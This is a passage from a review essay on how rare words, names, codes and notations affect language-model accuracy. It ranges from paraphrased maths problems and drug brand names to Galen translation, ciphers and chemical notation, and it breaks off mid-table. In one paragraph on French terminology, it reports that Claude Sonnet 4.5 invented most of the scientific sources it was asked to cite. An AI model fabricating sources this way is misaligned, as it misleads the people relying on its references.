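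The mathematics scores are surprisingly low. Apart from the smallest Qwen model, all the models in the table usually score about 90% or more on the original GSM8K, but only Llama comes close to that here. The Qwen models also stop improving at 14 billion parameters. Llama solved 89% of the problems in the more common wording, so unsolvable paraphrases cannot be the main reason for the low scores. The test set-up is a more likely cause. For example, the prompt may have discouraged the models from working through the steps, or the marking software may have misread some final answers.

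With a fault of this kind, the true effect of wording could be larger or smaller than the measured 8 points. If the software missed a fifth of all correct answers, whatever the wording, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. But if the rarer wording led to longer or less tidy answers that the software misread more often, part of the 8-point gap would come from those misreadings rather than from failures to solve the problem. Scoring answers to the original wording with the same software would have helped to tell these cases apart, but the mathematics results compare only the two paraphrases.

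Two other details are odd. Lu and colleagues report that every problem a model solved in the rarer wording, it also solved in the more common one. Among 469 problems, DeepSeek-V3 solved 59 only in the more common wording (b = 59) and none only in the rarer wording (c = 0). Models often change a few answers even when they get the same question twice, so a count of exactly zero is hard to believe. The second is in the paper's frequency statistics. In the set with 738 pairs, 81% of the "high-frequency" versions have a value below 2.0, compared with 64% of the "low-frequency" versions, but the high-frequency share should be smaller. The table labels this set as translation, although 738 is the number of mathematics pairs, so the table may contain a mistake.

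The rarer versions also score about two school grades higher on a standard readability formula (6.4 against 4.4), so they differ in more than word frequency.

The study's translation results are weaker evidence than they appear, because rarer wording can lower a score even when the model understands it. DeepSeek-V3's translations from English scored higher with the more common wording in 99 of 100 languages on BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. The references are translations of the original sentences. In one example, the original mentions two songs from a movie, and the rarer version has "two musical selections from the cinematic production". A faithful Serbian translation of that phrase shares fewer words with the reference, so it scores lower.

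In another example, the paraphrase with rarer words changes the meaning. The original begins "Feral children may have experienced severe child abuse or trauma", and the paraphrase begins "Untamed children may have undergone intense child exploitation or mental harm". Exploitation differs from abuse, and "feral children" is the established term. The paraphrase with more common words keeps "feral" and "child abuse".

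The study makes it plausible that models solve more problems when the wording is everyday, because the difference goes in the same direction across all the models and tasks. The study is weak evidence that the difference is 8 points.

### Brand and generic names of drugs

Drug names avoid much of the trouble with paraphrases, because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same substance, as Advil and ibuprofen do. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to build RABBITS, a test based on the medical exam question sets MedQA and MedMCQA.

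To choose which drug names to swap, the researchers started from a US government database that linked 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brand names. They removed brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Physicians then looked for swaps that made no clinical sense, such as the brand name of a skin cream in a question about an intravenous drug. The final list had 525 pairs, and the researchers kept 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA for the test.

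| Model | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 72.4% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 78.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 77.9% | 71.6% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% |

Gallifant and colleagues report a drop of 1 to 10%, averaging about 4%. Two of the 23 models did a little better with brand names. Some commercial models' scores look unreliable, since GPT-3.5 Turbo got 97% and beat GPT-4o by 7 points. All of these models are more than two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

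The larger models were right more than 97% of the time when the researchers gave them multiple-choice questions about which brand name matched which generic name. Missing knowledge of the brand names therefore does not explain the drop in exam scores after the swap. However, choosing a match from a short list is easier than making the connection unprompted in the middle of a clinical problem.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the test questions in training. A memorised question would contain the generic name, so a brand name could disrupt the match. Using infini-gram, they found eight-token overlaps with Dolma for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA. But scores fell more on MedMCQA, despite its smaller overlap. They argue that this is expected, presumably because a model can still recognise a heavily memorised question after one name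 has changed. Memorisation would then explain why MedQA scores fell less, but not why MedMCQA scores fell.

They also tested an OLMo model trained on Dolma, which lost nothing on MedQA and 3 points on MedMCQA. This result adds little evidence because the model scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Its score had little room to fall, and it had evidently not memorised many answers.

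Better support comes from versions of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further for medicine. The original 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 60% to 53% when the questions used brand names. One of the medical versions scored 85% on the original questions but fell to 70% with brand names. If its extra training had taught it medicine in general, its score should have fallen less. Its developers may have trained it on questions very similar to the tests.

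### Overall and contextual frequency

The drug study also raises the question of which kind of frequency matters. A term's overall frequency is its rate in the whole training text, while its contextual frequency is its rate in the kind of text the question resembles, such as medical exams.

For most drugs, brand names are rarer on both counts. Gallifant and colleagues counted the names in four open collections:

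| Collection | Median count, generic names | Median count, brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 136,682 | 698 |
| RedPajama | 42,549 | 84 |
| The Pile | 28,074 | 19 |
| C4 | 5,454 | 26 |

These medians cover many obscure brands that the test did not use, so they exaggerate the contrast for the 525 chosen pairs. The mean count for a brand name in Dolma is about 234,000, over 300 times the median, so a few very common names account for most of the occurrences.

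Exam questions, however, hardly ever use brand names. In the two collections, the researchers could make 1,442 swaps from generic to brand names but only 29 from brand to generic. A name such as Tylenol may be common on ordinary web pages but unusual in an exam question about liver damage.

Overall frequency and contextual frequency lead to different predictions for such names. Suppose a brand name occurs 900,000 times in the training text, with only 1,000 of those in exam-style text, and the generic name occurs 300,000 times, with 50,000 in exam-style text. The brand name should make the question easier if overall frequency matters, but harder if contextual frequency matters. Gallifant and colleagues did not report results drug by drug, and 29 swaps were too few to test the reverse direction, so their study cannot show which prediction is correct.

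White and Arase come closer to comparing them, although only for grammar. For each test sentence, they looked up how often its neighbouring content words, such as a verb and its object, occur together in a large collection of American English. In sentences with common words, 18% of these pairs never occurred there, compared with 86% in sentences with very rare words. The models' average accuracy was only 1.5 points lower on the sentences with very rare words.

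They then compared sentences of the same grammatical type and in the same frequency band. Accuracy rose from 75.8% in the quarter with the least familiar word combinations to 78.0% in the quarter with the most familiar. So how familiar the word combinations are has a small effect even when overall frequency is roughly constant. The effect could be larger for questions that depend on facts, since the surrounding words may help a model recall the right fact, but that needs a separate test.

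### Defined dummy words

Some words are common overall but almost never appear in the context where a question uses them. In *MMLU-SR*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) created thousands of such cases from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by replacing important terms with arbitrary words and supplying definitions. In one question, "Hat" replaces "enzyme assay" and is defined as any laboratory technique for measuring enzyme activity in a sample. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that understands a concept should cope with a new label for it.

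GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out the terms and defined them, and the researchers corrected the definitions they found inaccurate. They made three versions of the test, with replacements in the questions, in the answer options, or in both.

| Model | Original | Questions changed | Answers changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.1% | 71.0% | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 76.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
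| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 69.5% |

The losses of 14 to 19 points in the last column are much larger than those from brand names, but only part of them can be due to the labels. A definition often contains less information than the term it replaces. One answer option describes Tay-Sachs disease as a rare genetic disorder that progressively destroys nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. GPT-4 interpreted this as Huntington's disease, which also fits the definition. The name "Tay-Sachs" would have made the intended disease clear.

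One subject, "moral scenarios", also distorts the results. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 81% to 14% when the answer options changed. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score this low suggests that the new options were faulty or that GPT-4o systematically misread them. The humanities average gives each of its 13 subjects equal weight, so this subject alone accounts for about 5 of the 12 points GPT-4o lost there.

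The changed questions are also longer and more awkward, and the model has to apply an unfamiliar definition while ignoring the ordinary meaning of "Hat". A control that kept the original term and added the same definition would have shown how much harm the extra text does. Without it, the study shows that the models of 2024 relied on familiar labels to some extent, but not how much. It is even weaker evidence about rarity, because many of the dummy words are common. Invented drug names are a better test of how a model handles a new word, because they have no ordinary meaning to ignore.

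### When commoner words did not help

More common words do not always improve a model's answers to technical questions. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, gave GPT-4o 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions in their original form and in several degraded forms, with ten runs of each. One degraded form replaced the technical terms with vaguer or more colloquial expressions, and this did not improve the answers.

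| What changed | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 53% | 49% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 41% |
| Clarity and accuracy | 40% | 43% |

The average score on the original questions was 52%. Changing the terminology shifted it by +1 and −3 points, which could be due to chance, since each average has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. A 3-point difference is one question in 33. Unclear sentences lowered scores much more than vague terms did.

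The paper's example shows why the terms may have mattered so little. The original question asks which process of an ideal gas has certain properties, and the severe version asks what "kind of gas step" has them. But both versions keep the symbols ΔU = 0 and ΔH = 0 (unchanged internal energy and enthalpy), and anyone who knows the subject can work out the rest from those. The result therefore applies to questions where other clues remain. The example also shows a problem with the test, because the moderate version replaces "process" with "phase", which means something else in thermodynamics.

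In a larger study, *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked patients' questions about whether a treatment works, in technical or plain wording. For example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" was paired with "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

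The study measured consistency rather than accuracy. Another model classified each answer by the direction of the evidence it reported, and the researchers counted how often two answers agreed. When they asked the same question twice, the answers agreed 76.1% of the time for technical wording and 75.5% for plain wording. When one question asked whether a treatment works and the other whether it does not work, agreement fell to 71.5% for technical wording and 71.9% for plain wording. Reversing the question clearly reduced agreement, but the difference between technical and plain wording was not significant.

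This is reassuring only for a system that already has the right documents, because all the models were given the same trial summaries, which contained the technical terms even when the question did not. A model's answers could also be consistent but all wrong. Yun and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, a search system may find different documents for a plain question than for a technical one. They cite earlier work in which models gave relevant medical references much more reliably for experts' questions than for the public's.

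### When a precise rare term could help

The plain question about womb cancer is easier to read but broader. Uterine carcinosarcoma is one uncommon type of womb cancer, and treatment after surgery could include drugs other than chemotherapy. A correct answer to the plain question might therefore be wrong for a patient with uterine carcinosarcoma.

A rare term can also direct a model to the right part of what it has learned. The strength of the clue depends on how much of the term's use concerns the topic:

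P(topic | term) = occurrences of the term in text about the topic / all occurrences of the term.

Suppose "uterine carcinosarcoma" occurs 5,000 times in the training text, and 4,900 of those occurrences (98%) are in passages about that tumour. Suppose "womb cancer" occurs 100,000 times, but only 1,000 of those occurrences (1%) are in passages about that tumour. The rare term is then a far better clue that a passage is about the tumour, even though it occurs one-twentieth as often.

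This advantage depends on the model having learned the term. It probably has if the term occurs 5,000 times in the training data, but it may not have if the term occurs only five times. In that case, a more common description could work better even though it is less exact. Larger models need fewer occurrences to learn a term, so as models improve, the precise term should become the better choice even when it is rarer. None of these studies measured how often a term must occur before it works better than a more common description.

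Paired tests tend to miss the benefit of precise terms because of how researchers choose the pairs. Lu and colleagues kept only sentences whose rarer and more common versions seemed to mean the same, and they discarded 44% of the mathematics problems. This check would exclude a technical term with no common equivalent. Their results therefore apply more to choosing between "purchase" and "buy" than between "carcinosarcoma" and "cancer". Rewording a question to avoid errors on rare terms also risks losing the distinction the user asked about.

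### Grammar and sentence probability

Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their law. They write a model's average loss on a sentence, the mean of −ln p over its tokens, as

loss(x) = −ln sfreq(x) + approximation error + effect of context.

The approximation error arises because a model may misestimate how common a word is, and the last term arises because context makes some words more or less predictable. If one paraphrase is frequent enough to outweigh the largest possible errors for both, its loss must be lower. This proves only that the model assigns that paraphrase a higher probability. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss does not guarantee a better answer.

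In tests of grammar, rarer words can make sentences much less probable with little loss of accuracy. White and Arase's sentence pairs cover 67 grammatical constructions, with 1,000 pairs for each construction in each of three frequency bands. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, each word became about 13 times less probable on average, and a five-word sentence about 400,000 times less probable. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points, because rarity lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair.

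One pair, for example, contrasts "this reformist" with "these reformist". A model may assign "reformist" a low probability in both phrases and still give the phrase with the singular "this" a higher probability than the other.

The averages hide large differences between constructions. The table gives the mean accuracy of six models on four of them.

| What the model must get right | Common words | Very rare words |
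|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb can be passive | 79.9% | 65.8% |
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| Whether "himself" or "herself" fits the noun | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| Agreement between noun and verb across a relative clause | 65.5% | 74.6% |

The first three depend on knowing something about the particular word. To choose between "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must know that one can readjust something but cannot normally flounce it. Agreement depends mostly on visible endings, which work the same way for rare words. It even improved here, probably because common words have misleading associations, such as "bags" in "The man bags", which could be a noun or a verb.

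Algayres and colleagues found a similar division between grammar and meaning in their small models. Their meaning test swaps two equally rare words between sentences, so that "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Each word appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, so its rarity affects both equally. A second test swaps forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and a third tests agreement. The table shows how much accuracy falls from the most frequent words to the least frequent.

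| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Form of the word | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

As words became rarer, performance fell most on meaning and least on agreement. With the larger training text, performance on agreement had no statistically reliable relationship with frequency (average rank correlation 0.48, p = 0.35). Tokenisation may be part of the reason. If the plural "-s" is a separate token, a model can check agreement without knowing anything about the noun.

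When Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about 5 points for the rarest words, but grammar scores usually fell. This fits the idea that a model mostly lacks information about the meaning of words that were rare in its training data.

Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested subject-verb agreement and the use of words such as "himself". They found that a noun's frequency was unrelated to accuracy, even across nouns whose frequencies differed by a factor of 10,000. Models did consistently better with some nouns than with others, and largely the same nouns were easy or hard across models and tasks.

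These results probably differ from the later ones because the studies tested different constructions and different ranges of word counts. Yu and colleagues tested rules that apply to almost any noun, and found that models could learn a new noun's grammatical behaviour from a few examples. If a few examples are enough, a noun that occurs a thousand times has little advantage over one that occurs a hundred times. Algayres and colleagues included words that occurred once or never, and even a simple rule is harder to apply to those. A rare technical term is therefore more likely to impair a model's understanding of a sentence than its ability to write the sentence correctly, so fluent text is poor evidence that the model has understood the term.

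## Specialist names, codes and notation

Translation is a good test of how well a model handles a rare technical term, because a translation requires a specific meaning that an expert can check against the original. A small study of ancient medical Greek found a very strong link between rare words and bad translations. A code or notation may be rare even when the idea it represents is common.

### Rare words in Galen

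*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Each model translated the same 20 passages of about 220 words, ten from each work. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of bodily qualities in continuous prose and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a book of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, that nobody had translated into English.

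At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then agreed on a final list. The score for a translation is

100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words.

In a 280-word translation, one critical error lowers the score by about 9 points. The researchers counted any score below 87 as a failure, so a passage of that length with two critical errors would fail.

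The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the drug book. The 30 translations of *On Mixtures* contained 5 critical errors, and those of the drug book contained 57. Of those 57 errors, 20 concerned minerals, 15 plants and 7 the properties of drugs.

To test whether rarity could explain the failures, Zainaldin and colleagues looked up every word in Diorisis, a collection of 10 million words of Ancient Greek, most of it literary. They counted dictionary forms, so all the endings of a noun count together. For each passage,

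rare-term ratio = (words absent from Diorisis + words that occur there fewer than 50 times) / all words.

Passage 10 of the drug book has 228 words. Diorisis lacks 76 of them and has fewer than 50 occurrences of another 23, so the ratio is 99/228, or 43.4%. A word that occurs 50 times in 10 million words has a Zipf value of 3.7, between those of "dumpling" and "muffin" in British subtitles. The measure therefore counts many moderately uncommon words as rare.

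| Drug-book passage | Rare-term ratio | Average score of the three models | Critical errors, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 99.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 17.0% | 96.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.1% | 94.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 19.3% | 89.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 19.3% | 95.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 79.1 | 6 |
| 9 | 20.5% | 90.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 86.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 39.7% | 29.2 | 26 |
| 10 | 43.4% | 38.5 | 17 |

(The paper's main text gives 40.7% for passage 8, but its own counts, 92 rare words out of 232, give 39.7%.)

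### What ten passages can show

Across the ten passages, the correlation between the rare-term ratio and the score is −0.97, but passages 8 and 10 account for much of that. Without them, the correlation is −0.71, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). With only eight passages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.94 to nearly zero, so the link among ordinary passages could be very strong or almost absent. No passage has a ratio between 23% and 40%, so the study cannot show where in that range translations start to fail.

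All three models failed on the two passages with the most rare words. It is less certain that rarity caused the failures. Both passages name many drug ingredients, and a list of ingredients gives a reader fewer clues to an unfamiliar word than an argument does. Errors in the only available edition of the Greek text may also have contributed.

The number of rare words does not fully explain the failures either. Assuming every critical error fell on a rare word, the models made critical errors on about 7.5% of the rare words in passages 8 and 10, but on only 1.4% of those in the other eight passages. The rare words in the two worst passages were therefore harder as well as more numerous. Even in those two passages, most rare words did not lead to a critical error, so the correlation would be much weaker if measured word by word.

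Scholars cannot say for certain what some of the mistranslated words refer to, such as the copper mineral *chalkitis*. But many have clear English equivalents, including *elelisphakos* (sage), *chartēs* (papyrus) and *malagma* (an emollient plaster). English text about sage is plentiful, so the difficulty was probably the rare Greek name rather than the plant itself. The models handled more common technical terms well, such as *krasis* ("mixture"). Zainaldin and colleagues did not ask the models to translate the missed words on their own, so it is unclear whether the models had never learned them or failed to recall them in context.

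The models may also have done better on *On Mixtures* because they had trained on its published translations. This probably matters less than vocabulary, because the drug book averages 93.1 without its three worst passages (3, 8 and 10), only about 2 points below *On Mixtures*.

COMET, a widely used program that rates translations, almost completely missed the failures. The experts scored passages 8 and 10 about 57 points below the rest of the drug book, but COMET scored them only about 5 points lower. It gave 73.3 to a translation that the experts had scored at zero. A reader who knows no Greek could not notice such errors either. Each model translated each passage only once. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

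### Codes for disease features

Rare-disease researchers record patients' symptoms with codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, in which ptosis (a drooping eyelid) is HP:0000508. A model has to memorise these codes, as it does Gene Ontology codes. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *When Less Is Not More*, asked GPT-4o for the codes of 11,225 terms, and it got 1,476 right (13.1%).

Hier and colleagues sorted the terms into eight groups by frequency. Accuracy was highest in the most frequent group and fell below 20% after the second group. Their 87% error rate was far higher than the 40% to 60% reported in earlier studies. They argue that those studies tested too many common terms, which made the models look more accurate than they were.

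The frequencies come from the ontology's own records, which link diseases to their features, not from training text. A term's frequency is the number of times those records use it. This count is a reasonable proxy for frequency in training text if papers about a disease print the codes of its features, but Hier and colleagues could not check whether they do.

They also fitted a formula that uses a term's frequency and length to predict whether GPT-4o will get its code right. Frequency had a much larger effect than length. When the formula predicted a right answer, it was correct 80% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the codes that GPT-4o got right. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o is long out of date and a program can look the codes up.

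### Specialist terms in French

A translator of specialist texts needs the term specialists use in the other language, and a literal translation may not be good enough. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms, half from earth science and half from language technology. Each term came with a sentence that used it. A professional translator checked the answers against term banks and collections of specialist text. A model got full credit for naming the established term first, partial credit for listing it as a less common option, and none for missing it.

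Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, followed by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4o last. Some wrong answers were close enough to help a translator find the right one. For example, a model translated "mineral assemblage" as *assemblage minéral*, but French geologists usually write *assemblage minéralogique*. Other wrong answers were misleading, such as *séisme de mégaséquence* for "megathrust earthquake", because *mégaséquence* refers to a sequence of rock layers rather than a fault.

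Minder and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in each answer. Average confidence was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the ranges overlapped heavily, so high stated confidence is weak evidence that a term is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence fell the most when it was wrong, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong. All four models reported more confidence in earth science, although Claude and GPT-5.2 were slightly more accurate in language technology.

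Minder and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to support each term with a scientific source and a sentence from it, and not to invent either. Most of the sources it gave did not exist, and the researchers could not find any of the sentences anywhere. The model's accuracy also fell with this request, though they caution that scores vary from run to run.

The study did not measure how often the terms occur in text, and its list ranges from "neural network" and "open source" to "diarization system". The results therefore describe specialist vocabulary in general and don't show whether the rarer terms caused more of the errors.

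### The extra step in an unfamiliar notation

A problem in a rare notation often requires one more step than the same problem in its usual form. Take the sum 47 + 22 = 69. In base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, the same sum is 57 + 26 = 105. One way to solve the base-8 version is:

1. Translate into ordinary numbers: 57 is 5 × 8 + 7 = 47, and 26 is 2 × 8 + 6 = 22.
2. Add: 47 + 22 = 69.
3. Translate back: 69 is 1 × 64 + 0 × 8 + 5, which base 8 writes as 105.

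Base-10 addition requires only the second step. A model that skips the other two will answer 83, which is correct for the much more common base-10 problem. The model could also add directly in base 8, but then it has to carry at 8 instead of 10, a rule that training text seldom illustrates.

Suppose a model translates the notation correctly with probability t and then solves the problem with probability s. Its accuracy in the rare notation is

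t × s.

Suppose a model solves 95% of problems written in a common notation, and correctly translates 80% of problems from a rare notation into the common one. If it solves the rare versions by translating them first, its accuracy on them is 76%. Testing the same problems in both notations therefore gives an estimate of how often the model translates correctly, here 76/95 = 80%. The estimate fails if the rare notation allows a shortcut that solves the problem without translation, as chemical notation sometimes does.

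### Common and uncommon ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". All 25 possible shifts follow the same rule, but some are far more common than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. This makes shift ciphers unusually useful for testing the effect of rarity separately from the effect of difficulty.

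*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three shifts most common in the web collection C4 (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on the other 22. Accuracy did not follow frequency exactly, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in C4.

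In a sorting test that serves as a useful control, GPT-4 put lists of words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For lists of numbers, descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's accuracy was nearly the same for both (80% and 82%). So GPT-4's accuracy differed substantially only when the frequencies did.

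GPT-4's wrong answers were often plausible English. With a shift of 2, for example, it decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". *Embers of Autoregression* explains this with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | coded text) ∝ p(coded text | answer) × p(answer).

A model that had fully learned the shift cipher would rule out every answer except the right one, however common or rare that answer was. A model that has learned it poorly is left with several possible answers and favours the most ordinary sentence. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% when the right answer was a natural sentence to 13% when it was a jumble of words.

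Working step by step reduced the gap. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with an ordinary prompt but averaged 32% when the prompt showed it how to work through the letters. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the much more common 13 on natural sentences, but still did better with 13 on less natural ones.

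The change is even clearer with acronyms. GPT-4 correctly formed words from the first letters of a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%, though it used far more tokens on the second letters. On simple tasks like these, the accuracy gap has mostly closed for models that reason step by step, and the main remaining difference is that the rare version takes more computation. The accuracy gap persists in weaker models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions helped most with the less common shifts and, among reasoning models, improved weaker ones such as o3-mini at its low setting. A model that can run code can decode any shift with a short program.

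### Redefined and invented symbols

A familiar symbol with a new meaning is difficult in a different way, because the model has to ignore the symbol's usual meaning. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of the C programming language, along with formal rules for every symbol, and asked for the final values of the variables.

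In one version of the test, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that + meant subtract and − meant add. The expression 9 + 4 − 2 normally equals 11, but under the swapped rules it equals 9 − 4 + 2 = 7. In another version, characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that is rare in modern text, replaced the operators and keywords. The stated rules conflict with the symbols' usual meanings in the first version. The second removes that conflict, so the model only has to apply the rules to symbols it has rarely seen.

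The models reached up to 90% accuracy on short programs with standard symbols. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the symbols' meanings changed and the programs became more complex, so the drop due to notation alone may be smaller. Tokenisation also differs between the versions. A typical short program took 81 tokens in standard notation and 142 in the ancient script, which gives the model more to process. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the effect of this difference separately.

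*Embers of Autoregression* describes a similar finding by Wu and colleagues (2023), who told models to assume that Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The models became less accurate, although the new rule is no harder than the real one.

Familiar symbols can also help. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used puzzles about how languages build their numbers, often without stating the operation, as in "twenty three" for 20 + 3. Models solved more of the puzzles when the researchers wrote the missing operations with their usual symbols, except for o1-mini, a small reasoning model that already solved nearly all of them.

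### Chemical names and structural codes

Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways. "Quinine" is the common name of a malaria drug. The drug can also be written as a SMILES string or by its systematic name, (R)-(6-methoxyquinolin-4-yl)((2S,4S,8R)-8-vinylquinuclidin-2-yl)methanol, which follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SMILES is used throughout chemical databases, while IUPAC names are also common in papers and patents.

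*Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (October 2026) compared these forms by asking seven models the same questions about the same molecules. The table shows the results for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised for chemistry.

| Question | Common name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 38.8% | 2.1% |
| Does the molecule contain a benzene ring? | 76.7% | 94.6% |

Text about what a drug treats generally uses the drug's common name, so a model given a SMILES string has to recognise the molecule before it can answer. The string is more useful for identifying a benzene ring because it spells out the structure, which the name does not. All seven models were more accurate with names on the treatment question and with SMILES on the benzene question, where SMILES improved accuracy by 13 to 28 points. A rare notation can therefore work better than a common name when the notation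 contains the answer.

Some current models lose very little accuracy when they read SMILES instead of chemical names. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) asked questions about how substances smell, using names in one version and SMILES in the other. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each kept more than 95% of their accuracy when SMILES replaced the names. The DeepSeek models' accuracy fell from 57–59% to 44–46%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 52.7% with names but barely above chance with SMILES.

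These results conflict less with ChemDFM's than they appear to. A chemist can partly work out a smell from a molecule's structure (many esters, for example, smell fruity), so a model may be able to answer without identifying the substance. A drug's use is much harder to infer from its structure. The models whose scores fell least on the smell test are also far larger and stronger than ChemDFM, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the question and how much from the model.

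Models still often write the notation incorrectly. In *ChemInsight* (November 2026), they converted common names into IUPAC names correctly 44.5% to 78.8% of the time, and into SMILES only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Chemists and ordinary chemical software are almost always right. Models have improved, though. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o got none right when asked for IUPAC names from SMILES strings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35% to 44%. On simpler molecules, each with a benzene ring and a few attached groups, o3-mini reached about 80% at its medium and high settings.

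Models do even worse with rarer formats. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) had models write a molecule from a description and measured how similar the result was to the correct structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. With SMILES, GPT-5.4-Mini scored slightly below a specialised chemistry model, which scored 0.68. It scored only 0.30 with MolJSON and 0.24 with CML, which list a molecule's atoms and bonds as structured data. Rarity may not be the only reason, because these formats are also much longer than SMILES and so leave more room for mistakes.

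For some tasks, the systematic name works better than the structural code. *CoTox* (2025) tested models on predicting drug toxicity, and all but one did better with IUPAC names than with SMILES. An IUPAC name may be very rare, but it consists of common chemical terms. The IUPAC name of the painkiller etodolac, for instance, includes a term for the molecule's acid group, whereas in SMILES the model has to identify the group from the symbols.

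### Little-used programming languages

Programming languages allow a direct test because a computer can check whether a program works. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript or one of five "esoteric" languages, designed as jokes or experiments. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. The researchers used the number of public projects labelled with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for how often the language appears in training data.

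The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even though the prompt included each language's documentation. Three solved examples raised scores by less than a point on average, and five rounds of feedback from running the program did not help much either.

The results were very different when the models could work as agents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the models could write files, run code without limit and submit each answer up to three times. This second study left out Unlambda because its programs run too slowly.

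| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
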